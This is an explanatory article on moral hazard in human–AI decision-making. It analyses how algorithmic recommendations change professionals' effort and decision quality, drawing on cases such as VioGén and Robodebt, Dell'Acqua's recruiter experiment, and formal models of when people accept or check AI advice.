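# Moral hazard in human–AI decision-making: how algorithmic recommendations change professional effort and the quality of decisions

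## Moral hazard when a professional decides with an algorithm's advice

Moral hazard in human–AI decision-making is the tendency of professionals to put less effort into a decision when an algorithm advises them than the people affected would want. It can arise wherever a professional receives such advice but makes the final decision, including in hospitals, police stations, courts, welfare offices and refugee agencies. The idea comes from economics and is much older than AI. It differs from the more familiar worry that people trust computers too much.

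When a radiologist opens a mammogram, the screen may already show that an AI found no sign of cancer. She can spend several minutes studying the images, last year's scan and the referral letter, or she can glance at the images and confirm the AI's reading. Either way, the same report goes out under her name. If the AI was right, nobody will know which she did. If it was wrong, the patient may find out a year later, when it is hard to tell whether a careful reader would have seen the tumour.

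Economists call the hospital, and behind it the patient, the *principal*, meaning the party for whom someone else decides. The radiologist is the *agent*. Her *effort* is the burdensome work of reaching a decision, which covers time, attention, tests, records read and meetings held. This effort is hidden because the hospital sees only her report, not how she reached it. She has final authority because the AI's output takes effect only if she signs. That output may be a *prediction*, which estimates an outcome (a 3% chance of cancer), or a *recommendation*, which proposes a specific action (recall this patient). She *overrides* a recommendation when she departs from it.

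### From fire insurance to the reading room

Insurers were the first to use the term "moral hazard". A shopkeeper who is fully insured against fire loses little if his shop burns down, so he takes less care with the stove, and the insurer cannot watch him. Employers have the same problem with staff. When a salesman has a bad month, his employer cannot tell from the sales figures alone whether he was idle or unlucky. A fixed salary gives him no reason to work harder, while pay by results also lowers his income when he is unlucky.

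Let *p(e)* be the chance of a right decision at effort *e*, *V* the value of a right decision to the principal, and *k(e)* the burden of the effort on the agent. Only a share *s* of the value reaches the agent, through pay, reputation or conscience. A principal who takes the agent's burden into account would like her to continue until *Vp′(e) = k′(e)*, where the value of another minute's work equals its burden. She stops where *sVp′(e) = k′(e)*, which is too early if *s* is below 1 and each minute raises the chance of a right decision by less than the one before.

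This moral hazard can arise without an algorithm, but an algorithm improves the result of making little effort. A radiologist without AI who barely looks at a scan has to guess, and bad guesses come to light fairly quickly. With AI, she can barely look and still give a tolerable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is right in 60% of cases after a glance and 90% after a full reading, while the AI alone is right in 85%. If a full reading is still right in 90% of cases when she has the AI, it adds only 5 percentage points of accuracy instead of 30, and it takes just as long. She will accept the AI's reading whenever her own share of that small gain is worth less to her than the time.

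*Effort crowd-out* is the fall in effort caused by showing a professional the algorithm's output, and it is not always moral hazard. The hospital might agree that 5 points on an easy scan are not worth six minutes and prefer her to spend them on a harder one. In that case the AI has saved time. It is moral hazard when the hospital or the patient would have wanted her to spend those minutes on the easy scan.

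A hospital and its patients may also want different things. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an extreme case of such a conflict in its brief *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Its software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. This was roughly the effort management had asked for, but not the effort that the claimants, who bore the consequences, would have wanted, and the claimants' standard is the one that matters for moral hazard.

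### Automation bias, underweighting and deskilling

A professional may approve a wrong answer because of incentives, but also because of *automation bias*, the psychological tendency to favour automated output whatever the incentives. The EDPS describes it as accepting an output as valid primarily because an automated system produced it. A radiologist with this bias may study a scan for as long as she did before using AI and still see what the AI's reading led her to expect.

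Changing the radiologist's incentives can help separate reduced effort from automation bias, for example by paying her for accuracy or announcing that a colleague will re-read a random tenth of her cases. If she then spends longer on each scan and catches more of the AI's errors, reduced effort was at least part of the problem. If she was already working hard and keeps making the same mistakes, bias is the better explanation. Both can occur together, and accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish them. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong. The regulator classifies this as automation bias, but the same drop would appear if the radiologists had simply looked less closely. *Overreliance* is a neutral term for accepting the output in cases where the professional's own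 careful judgement would have been better.

*Underweighting* is the opposite error, in which the professional gives the output less influence than its accuracy warrants. The sign is a series of overrides that lead to worse decisions than the recommendations would have. She may have worked hard on every override, but ignoring advice can also be a way to avoid the work of opening and interpreting the output, so time records matter here too.

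*Deskilling* is a loss of ability after long use of an aid. Researchers can test for it by switching off a radiologist's AI and giving her good reason to try. If she had only been saving effort, she should return to her old standard almost immediately, but if she has lost the skill, she will miss tumours even when she examines the scans carefully.

### Three comparisons

Whether the AI "helps" depends on what one compares the radiologist and her AI with. Three benchmarks are useful, and they can give different answers about the same hospital:

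- **The unaided human.** This shows whether introducing the algorithm improved on the previous practice.
- **The algorithm alone.** This shows whether the human's involvement adds anything to accuracy.
- **The same assisted human working with full effort.** This shows how much accuracy is lost because she holds back.

Suppose the radiologist alone gets 80% of cases right, the AI alone 85%, and the two together 83%. A hospital that compares this only with its results before the AI will report a success, although it would have made fewer mistakes by letting the AI decide alone. Now suppose the two together reach 87%. This is *complementarity*, which means that they do better together than either does alone. But if she could reach 92% with the same AI by reading every scan fully, reduced effort still lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. The two together can therefore outperform both the radiologist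 alone and the AI alone even when there is substantial moral hazard.

Full effort is the hardest benchmark to observe, so researchers have to approximate it, for example by paying for accuracy or by giving the same cases and AI output to readers with ample time. It is an upper limit rather than a target, since it would not make sense for a hospital to pay for every last minute of reading. Complementarity is not guaranteed. The EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines work better together among the flawed assumptions behind human oversight.

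### Measuring effort

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they use indirect measures. Time per case is the easiest to collect because software logs it, but a professional may read a case faster without paying less attention if the AI has marked the right spot. The number of records opened, tests ordered or meetings held more closely reflects how much information professionals gather. These counts can also mislead, because a doctor may order a test to protect herself from a complaint, and a committee can meet without discussing much.

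Another approach is to measure how often people accept wrong advice, usually by planting errors so that it is known which advice is wrong. X-ray security screening routinely uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners whether they caught them. EDPS recommends it for keeping operators alert, but the miss rate can also be used as a measure of effort. Because a missed item may reflect poor skill or bias rather than low effort, the best evidence combines accepted errors with time spent or records opened.

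Organisations usually have a cruder measure, the share of cases in which the professional followed the algorithm's advice. The best-known example comes from Spain.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the VioGén system in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will suffer further violence from him. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how it worked at the time. A police officer marked whether each of 35 risk indicators was present. The software added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determined the police protection the woman received. The officer could raise the level but not lower it.

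Officers reportedly left the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases, but the evidence for this widely repeated figure is thin. EDPS attributes it to the external audit by Eticas, but Eticas never measured it. The ministry had not granted access to the system's data, so the auditors took the number from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. Elsewhere, the audit gives the same number as the share of *officers* who did not alter the score, which is a different quantity. In 2024 officials told The New York Times, in an investigation reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. Either the rate had hardly changed in ten years or the officials were repeating the old number. The ministry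 has since introduced a new protocol through Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the 2014 figure describes an earlier version of the system.

Even if the 95% is exactly right, it does not measure how hard the officers worked. Suppose an officer properly checks a share *c* of cases and accepts the score unexamined in the rest, and that a proper check would justify a higher level in a share *u* of cases. Recorded agreement is then 1 − *cu*, so 95% agreement means only that *cu* = 0.05. A diligent officer with a good tool could produce that figure by checking every case when the score is too low in one case in twenty (*c* = 1, *u* = 0.05). An officer who accepts most of a bad tool's scores unexamined could also produce it, by checking one case in ten when the score is too low half the time (*c* = 0.1, *u* = 0.5). The formula assumes that officers pick cases to check at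 random. If they are good at spotting which scores are likely to be wrong, they can catch most of the errors while checking few cases.

The system's rules made the number even harder to interpret. Officers could not lower a level they thought was too high, and the statistics counted those cases as agreement. Officers also did much of their work before the score existed, when they conducted the interview and filled in the form. An officer who rushed the interview and marked every item "not present" would get a low score and then agree with it.

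Outcomes do not settle the question either. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women (56%) had scores of negligible or low risk. According to Eticas, about 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those two levels. They made up a smaller share of the killings than of the cases, so the score apparently carried some information. But the count does not show whether the officers in those 55 cases had, or could have obtained, facts that pointed to greater danger.

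The only hint about effort is an observation from 2020, cited by Eticas, that officers relied more on the automated score when the pandemic increased their workload. Moral hazard would produce that pattern, because officers with other work waiting have more reason to skip checking the score. But time pressure can also worsen automation bias, as EDPS notes from research on aviation, so the observation is weak evidence of moral hazard.

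Professionals can have high rates of agreement with an algorithm even when they would like to disagree with it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser in one of those offices could have studied every file carefully and still never have overridden the algorithm.

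An auditor with access to VioGén could learn much more than the 95% agreement rate shows by having a second officer thoroughly assess a random sample of cases without seeing the score. Those assessments would give an estimate of *u*, which the auditor could combine with the agreement rate to estimate *c*.

### Why a person keeps the last word

Lawmakers keep a human in charge partly because the professional may have *private information*, facts about the case that the algorithm lacks, and partly because someone has to answer for the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and disregard, override or reverse their output. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk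 uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to The National Law Review.

EU data protection law already distinguishes real human involvement in a decision from nominal involvement. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) cites European guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result. To enforce that rule, a regulator has to examine what the person did beyond signing off on the decision.

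Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but it does not address whether they have any reason to spend time checking. A radiologist with a full worklist and a fixed salary can know all about automation bias, be able to override the AI, and still find it sensible to accept the AI's reading.

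## Why a professional accepts advice instead of checking it

The radiologist in the mammogram example accepts the AI's reading when the extra accuracy from a full reading is worth less to her than the time it takes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formula for when a rational person accepts advice.

### The acceptance condition

The formula uses five quantities:

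- P_AI is the chance that the AI's answer to this case is right. The AI displays it as a confidence score, and the formula assumes that the scores are accurate, so that 85% of the answers marked "85%" are right.
- P_H is the chance that the radiologist would be right if she worked through the case herself.
- γ (gamma) is what a right decision is worth to her, in pay, reputation or satisfaction.
- β (beta) is what a wrong decision costs her.
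- λ (lambda) is the burden of working through the case, in the same units as γ and β.

If she accepts the AI's answer, she can expect

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI(γ + β) − β

If she does the work, her own accuracy replaces the AI's and she bears the burden λ whether or not she turns out to be right:

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ = P_H(γ + β) − β − λ

She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The two −β terms cancel, and dividing by γ + β gives the acceptance condition:

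P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The professional's stakes in a case are the sum of the reward γ and the penalty β, because changing a wrong decision to a right one earns her the reward and also spares her the penalty.

Suppose a professional's full reading is right with probability 0.90, the AI is right with probability 0.85, and the effort of reading is equivalent to a loss of λ = 2. If her stakes are 20, her threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.90 − 2/20 = 0.80. The AI's 0.85 is above it, so she accepts an answer that is more likely to be wrong than her own. Reading would add 5 percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 to her, which is less than the loss of 2 from the effort. If her stakes are 50, the threshold rises to 0.86 and the same 5 points are worth 2.5, so she does the reading. She switches at stakes of 40, where the 5 points are worth exactly 2.

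The AI's confidence varies from scan to scan, so she will read some scans herself and accept the AI's answer on others. With stakes of 20, she overrelies on every scan where the AI's confidence is between 0.80 and 0.90. The width of that band is λ/(γ + β). A longer worklist widens the band, because time spent on one scan is then taken from another.

The radiologist in this calculation has no automation bias and knows both probabilities exactly, so teaching her about the AI's weaknesses would change nothing. A bonus for solving cases independently, however, did reduce acceptance of advice in Holstein and colleagues' experiment.

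They treat the whole band as a misalignment of incentives, but only part of it is moral hazard, because some readings add too little to be worth her time. If a right decision instead of a wrong one is worth 1,000 to the patient, in the same units as her burden, the threshold that accounts for both the patient's interest and her burden is 0.90 − 2/1,000 = 0.898. When the AI's confidence is between 0.80 and 0.898, she accepts its advice even though the patient would want her to read the scan.

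Some evidence suggests that stakes matter in the way the formula implies. The third study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) varied whether participants had AI advice and whether anything was at stake. With nothing at stake, the advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Stakes raised accuracy by about 5.5 points among people who had the advice and made almost no difference among those without it. Even with stakes, the advice still lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Either the stakes were too small to justify the effort, or something other than effort, such as automation bias, caused most of the loss.

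### Checking part of the work

A radiologist usually has more than two choices. She might accept most of the AI's reading but spend a minute checking the parts of the image where it tends to go wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds this option. In its model, a worker either does a task herself or hands it to an AI and decides how carefully to check the result. The more she checks, the more of the AI's errors she catches, though with diminishing returns, and she redoes the task whenever she catches one.

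In the paper's numerical illustration, the worker alone is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The stakes per task are 14 for her and 26 for the institution she works for. Suppose doing a task herself takes effort she values at 2. If she accepts the AI's answer without checking it, she loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 in expected reward but saves 2 in effort, so she comes out 0.6 ahead. The institution, which in this illustration gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does, loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and saves 0.6, a net loss of 2.

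Checking could repair this if the worker catches more than about 38% of the AI's errors, since the two together are then right more often than she would be alone. Whether she checks depends on how quickly she finds errors. A worker who spots them easily gains from checking and will do it unprompted. If she finds few in the first minutes, checking isn't worth her time, so she accepts everything.

Huang and colleagues prove that small differences in workers' skill at checking can produce sharply different behaviour. The basic model assumes that all tasks are equally hard, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. A slight improvement in a worker's checking can therefore move her from doing every task herself to delegating every one. A manager who expects effort to fade gradually as staff get used to an AI could miss this switch. The change would probably be less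 abrupt on a mixed caseload, because the worker would first delegate the tasks the AI does well.

### How a better algorithm can lower accuracy

Under the acceptance condition, a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. When the AI is right 79% of the time, the radiologist with a threshold of 0.80 reads the scan herself and is right 90% of the time. If the hospital buys an AI that is right 81% of the time, she accepts its answer, and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. Accuracy returns to its old level only once the AI is right 90% of the time.

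*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) contains an early formal version of this argument. In its model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to hire, and an algorithm with precision *a* gives the candidate a score *x* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have density *a x*^(*a*−1), and bad candidates' scores have density *a*(1 − *x*)^(*a*−1). At *a* = 1 the two distributions are the same, so the score contains no information. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

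If a share *p* of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a candidate with score *x* is good:

P(good | *x*) = *p x*^(*a*−1) / [*p x*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can act on this probability, or she can investigate at a cost *C* and learn the truth for certain. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and *C* is below one half. She investigates only when her risk of error without investigating exceeds *C*, that is, when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

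A more precise algorithm produces clear-cut scores that are more trustworthy but also more frequent, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates. The table shows this effect when half the candidates are good and *C* = 0.2.

| Algorithm alone is right | Recruiter investigates | Recruiter with algorithm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% of candidates | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
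| 95% | 9% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

As the algorithm improves, accuracy first falls and then recovers, the U-shape that Dell'Acqua proves. The drop is small in this example. When the algorithm improves from 75% to 85%, the recruiter's investigations nearly halve while accuracy hardly changes, so the better algorithm mostly saves her effort.

The U-shape depends on assuming that a recruiter who investigates is never wrong. If that were true, no algorithm could make her more accurate than she is alone. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that if she could still be wrong after investigating, the curve would look more like a J, and she would be more accurate with a very good algorithm than without one. The model also measures accuracy but not the value of the time saved, so a fall in accuracy is not by itself a sign of moral hazard.

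### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters with at least a year's experience, whom he hired through an online freelancing platform. Each recruiter judged 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to an interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at maths. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

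He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an algorithm that was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases, and he told each group how accurate its algorithm was. The 75% and 85% algorithms were real prediction models from an earlier study, while the near-perfect one reported the true answer. All recruiters judged four résumés unaided, then practised on eight more, with the algorithm if they had one, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

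The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Over 99% algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

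The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 10 seconds longer on each résumé than those without AI. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about as long as those without AI and opened about as many sections of each résumé. They averaged 1.4 seconds less per résumé, which could easily be chance, although the margin of error includes a fall of almost 5 seconds. The experiment therefore offers no firm evidence that AI reduced recruiters' effort.

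The pattern also does not match the model, in which the recruiter works hardest when the algorithm is useless. In the experiment, the recruiters with the weak algorithm worked hardest. They may have needed extra time to weigh a doubtful recommendation against their own view, and the model does not include time spent weighing advice.

The evidence that recruiters decided more accurately with the "bad" AI than with the "good" one is weak. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from the HBS AI Institute, the Harvard institute where Dell'Acqua did the work, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the "bad" AI outperformed the others. But the two groups' decisions differed in accuracy by only 1 percentage point (p ≈ 0.5). A gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two algorithms had the same effect. The difference approaches conventional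 significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so part of it could reflect how sure the recruiters were rather than whom they chose.

The group averages also give a rough estimate of how recruiters using the 85% algorithm made their errors. Every recommendation was either to interview or to reject, so an override always turned a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The recruiters overrode about 26 recommendations in 100 and ended up with 74 right decisions instead of 85, which implies that they overrode about 18 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones. Since about 15 recommendations in 100 were wrong, they accepted about 7 wrong ones. They therefore made more than twice as many errors by overriding correct recommendations as by accepting wrong ones.

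Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker algorithm to experienced recruiters. The 75% algorithm raised accuracy over working without AI by 3.1 points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced and by 0.4 points among the rest. The near-perfect algorithm raised it by 10.9 points among the experienced recruiters and 16.8 points among the rest. He argues that experts keep thinking for themselves, which helps when the advice is flawed and hurts when it is nearly always right. This is plausible, but there were only 49 less experienced recruiters across all four groups, and the differences between them and the experienced recruiters are smaller than the margins of error.

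The study is still a working paper. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a later article by Dell'Acqua and others in *Organization Science*, lists it as one, and no replication appears to have been published.

### The algorithm on its own

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the experiment compares the wrong things. The more accurate algorithm alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. The recruiters with the 75% algorithm did no better than it would have done alone. Collins concludes that for a simple prediction task like this one, the employer should remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive.

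A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps explain how people can end up below the algorithm they are using. It describes someone who forms her own answer first and then sees the AI's:

accuracy together = P_H P_AI + P_H(1 − P_AI)(1 − F) + (1 − P_H)P_AI H

Here H is the chance that she switches to the AI's answer when hers is wrong and the AI's is right, and F is the chance that she switches when hers is right and the AI's is wrong. If she is right 72.3% of the time, like the unaided recruiters, the algorithm is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then she alone is right in about 11% of cases and the algorithm alone in about 24%. To be more accurate than the algorithm, she must keep her own answer more than twice as often in the first kind of case as in the second. Extra effort helps her only if it makes her better at telling the two kinds apart.

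Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The recruiters with the 85% algorithm read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% algorithm read "well" and "some mistakes". It is unclear whether the percentages or the wording changed their behaviour. If the wording did, an employer could keep the better algorithm and describe it more modestly.

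His objection defeats the advice to choose a less accurate algorithm, at least for tasks like this one. Replacing the 85% algorithm with the 75% one would have gained the employer only one percentage point, and even that gain is statistically doubtful. Letting the 85% algorithm decide alone would have gained about ten. But this alternative depends on the recruiters having hardly any private information. They saw a few facts on a screen and could not phone a referee or talk to the candidate. A caseworker who has just interviewed a family may know things that no algorithm does, and letting the algorithm decide alone would lose that knowledge.

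The experiment still supports a narrower version of Dell'Acqua's claim, that an organisation that insists on a human decision cannot assume a better algorithm will lead to better decisions. The better algorithm was 10 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one, but the recruiters' decisions did not measurably improve. Judging from the reported p-value, any true gain was probably no more than about 2 points. The experiment does not show that reduced effort is the reason, and the many overrides of correct recommendations suggest that reduced effort is at most part of the explanation.

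### Misjudging the algorithm

The acceptance condition and Dell'Acqua's main model both assume that the professional knows how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of scans of a certain type, but the radiologist believes the figure is 85%. Her threshold is 0.80, so she accepts its answers, and her chance of being right falls from 90% to 75%. This is overreliance, but it comes from a mistaken belief, and she would read those scans herself if she knew the true figure. She can also misjudge her own ability. If she overestimates it, her threshold is too high, and she will do work that adds nothing and override good advice.

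Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, examine what happens to such mistakes as the AI improves. Their model is purely theoretical. A worker has a fixed number of hours and divides them among projects. Each project takes some time to set up, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends *t* hours reviewing the result. If the AI alone succeeds with probability *A*, the project succeeds with probability

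1 − (1 − *A*)e^(−*t*)

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the *t* that she expects to yield the most successes in total, so her choice depends on what she believes *A* to be.

If a worker judges the AI correctly, she reviews less as it improves, puts less effort into each project, takes on more projects and succeeds in more of them, so total output rises. If she overrates the AI, she cuts her reviews too far, and output can fall as the AI improves. Qi and Wang prove that this happens whenever the overestimate is large enough, and that over some range the worker then achieves less than she would without AI. They call this the scaling paradox. If she underrates the AI, output never falls as the AI improves, but the gains are smaller than they could be.

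The table applies their model to a worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. The worker either overestimates or underestimates, by a factor of three, the parameter that turns the AI's scale (roughly, its size and computing power) into success. When the AI actually succeeds in 20% of projects, a worker who overrates it believes it succeeds in 49%, and one who underrates it believes it succeeds in 7%.

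| AI alone succeeds in | Successes if she judges it correctly | If she overrates it | If she underrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of projects | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

When the AI succeeds in 20% of projects, the worker who overrates it reviews each project for about 3 minutes, although 49 would be best. She completes about 96 projects, and fewer than a quarter succeed. Her mistake becomes harmless once the AI is good enough that she should not be reviewing. The sceptic still reviews past that point, and her losses keep growing for a while. With an AI that succeeds in 70% of projects, she would have about 54 successes instead of 70.

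In this example, an AI that fails half the time needs no review because the worker loses only the time spent on a failed project. That assumption may be reasonable for drafting advertisements, but it is clearly wrong for cancer screening, where the harm from one missed tumour can outweigh the time saved by many quick readings. If failure carried a heavy penalty, careful review would remain worthwhile even for much better AIs, and someone who overrated them could go on doing damage for longer.

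Dell'Acqua's second theorem implies that underrating the algorithm makes decisions more accurate. This seems to contradict the results above because the two models measure different things. Dell'Acqua's recruiter has no other work waiting and is never wrong when she investigates, so extra suspicion can only improve accuracy. Qi and Wang's worker has limited hours, and every unnecessary review takes time from another project. A radiologist who doubts the algorithm may therefore be more accurate on the scans she reads but leave more patients waiting.

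Experience does not necessarily correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang note that the same AI can be strong on one task and weak on another, and that new versions arrive before users have learned the limits of the old ones. The feedback users get also depends on what they decide. A doctor who follows a recommendation to operate may discover whether it was right, but if she overrides it, she often never learns what the operation would have shown.

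In the model, telling workers how well the AI performs always helps the workers, but whether it helps their employer depends on whether they had overrated or underrated the AI. The employer pays for the AI on every project and the worker does not, so even a well-informed worker reviews less than the employer would like. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and overrating the AI makes it worse. A worker who slightly underrates the AI reviews for longer, which is closer to what the employer wants, so correcting her belief would improve her own results but reduce the employer's profit.

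## When less effort makes decisions worse

A professional who checks an algorithm's output only lightly may still make better decisions than she did before she had it, depending on how good the algorithm is and how many of its errors she still catches.

### A thousand invented cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, professionals working without advice get 150 wrong. With advice, the number of errors equals the algorithm's errors, minus those the professionals correct, plus the new ones they make by overriding good advice.

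| | Algorithm's errors | Corrected | Added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | 150 |
| Better algorithm, careful checker | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Better algorithm, lax checker | 100 | 10 | 2 | 92 |
| Worse algorithm, lax checker | 200 | 20 | 2 | 182 |

With the better algorithm, the lax checker leaves 32 more errors than the careful one, but 58 fewer than professionals without advice and 8 fewer than the algorithm alone. A hospital that introduced this algorithm would gain even if all its staff became lax. With the worse algorithm, an equally lax checker leaves 182 errors, so the advice does harm.

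The lax checker catches 10% of the algorithm's errors in both cases. At that rate, advice makes decisions worse once the algorithm makes more than about 165 errors in 1,000 cases. The careful checker catches 60% of the errors and spoils about 2% of the right answers, so she could still benefit from an algorithm that makes about 330. An organisation that expects its staff to check lightly therefore needs a much more accurate algorithm.

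These figures leave out the time saved. Suppose an unaided decision and a careful check each take six minutes, and a lax check takes one. Lax checking then saves 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. With the better algorithm, it leaves 32 more errors than careful checking would, and with the worse one, 32 more than there would be without advice. Both cases save about 2.6 hours per extra error, although the hospital would probably call the first a success and the second a failure. That trade may be worth making if an error is a misfiled form, but not if it is a missed cancer.

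*Decision quality* is the value of the final decisions, regardless of the effort behind them. *Decision quality net of effort cost* is that value minus the burden of the work. Advice can lower decision quality and still raise the net value if it saves enough effort.

### Advice that comes before the investigation

In the 1,000 cases, advice does harm because the worse algorithm makes more errors than the professionals, who hardly check it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask in *Does AI Help or Harm?* whether advice can also lower decision quality when the professional understands it perfectly. In their model, a doctor sees the AI's output, decides how much more information to gather, and then chooses a treatment.

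The doctor's belief μ assigns a probability to each condition, or *state*, that the patient might have. If she acted at once, the best value she could expect would be

v(μ) = max over actions *a* of Σ μ(x) u(a, x)

where u(a, x) is the value of action *a* in state *x*. She can also gather information first. She does not know beforehand which way a test will move her belief, but her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one. If she thinks cancer 50% likely, for example, a test might take her to 90% or to 10% with equal chances.

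The cost of gathering information is her uncertainty beforehand minus her average uncertainty afterwards. Chen and colleagues allow many measures of uncertainty. The standard one is Shannon entropy, −Σ μ(x) log μ(x), which is zero when she is certain and highest when she considers all states equally likely.

The doctor gathers whatever maximises the value of her final action minus this cost. Let G(μ) be the value of that final action *before* the cost is subtracted, so that G measures decision quality. If the AI gives output *y* with probability α_y and moves her belief from μ₀ to μ_y, advice lowers decision quality when

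Σ α_y G(μ_y) < G(μ₀)

Chen and colleagues prove that no AI signal can do this, from any starting belief, if and only if G is convex. That means that for any two beliefs μ¹ and μ² and any weight *t* between 0 and 1,

G(tμ¹ + (1 − t)μ²) ≤ tG(μ¹) + (1 − t)G(μ²)

G is convex if a doctor who starts from a blend of two beliefs never decides better, on average, than one who first learns which of the two applies. In that case the AI never makes decisions worse on average, because the beliefs it produces average to μ₀, so the average of G over those beliefs is at least G(μ₀). If G is not convex, some blend of two beliefs leads to better decisions than learning which one applies. For a doctor who starts from that blend, an AI with two possible outputs that lead to exactly those beliefs makes decisions worse.

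If the doctor could not gather any information herself, G would equal v, which is always convex, so advice could never make her decisions worse. In this model, advice can therefore do harm only by changing what she learns afterwards.

### Two possible states

Many professional questions have two possible answers, such as whether a patient has cancer. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) had already studied a simple version of this kind of decision, with two states, two actions and the same reward for being right in either state. They use entropy to measure the effort of gathering information, and prove that a machine's input never lowers accuracy in this setting.

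Their decision-maker gathers information until she is sure enough to act, and how sure she needs to be does not depend on her starting belief, μ. Suppose she needs to be 90% sure. If μ is between 10% and 90%, she continues until her belief reaches one of those two values, and she is right 90% of the time. If μ is outside that range, she acts at once. Her accuracy is therefore the largest of μ, 1 − μ and 0.9, which is a convex function of μ that is flat in the middle and rises towards both ends.

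Suppose a radiologist thinks a suspicious shadow is 50% likely to be cancer, and on her own she would keep investigating until she was 90% sure. If an AI raises her estimate to 70%, she needs about a fifth less effort to reach 90% certainty, but she still gets there. If the AI raises it to 95%, she stops immediately and is right 95% of the time. She works less in both cases, and her accuracy never falls below 90%.

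Chen and colleagues extend this result to any two-state problem, with any number of actions, any payoffs and any cost of the kind they allow. If the doctor stops gathering at beliefs *a* and *b*, then for any starting belief *p* between them

G(p) = [(b − p)v(a) + (p − a)v(b)] / (b − a)

This is the straight line that joins v(a) to v(b). If part of a convex curve is replaced with a straight line between two of its points, the curve stays convex, so G passes the test.

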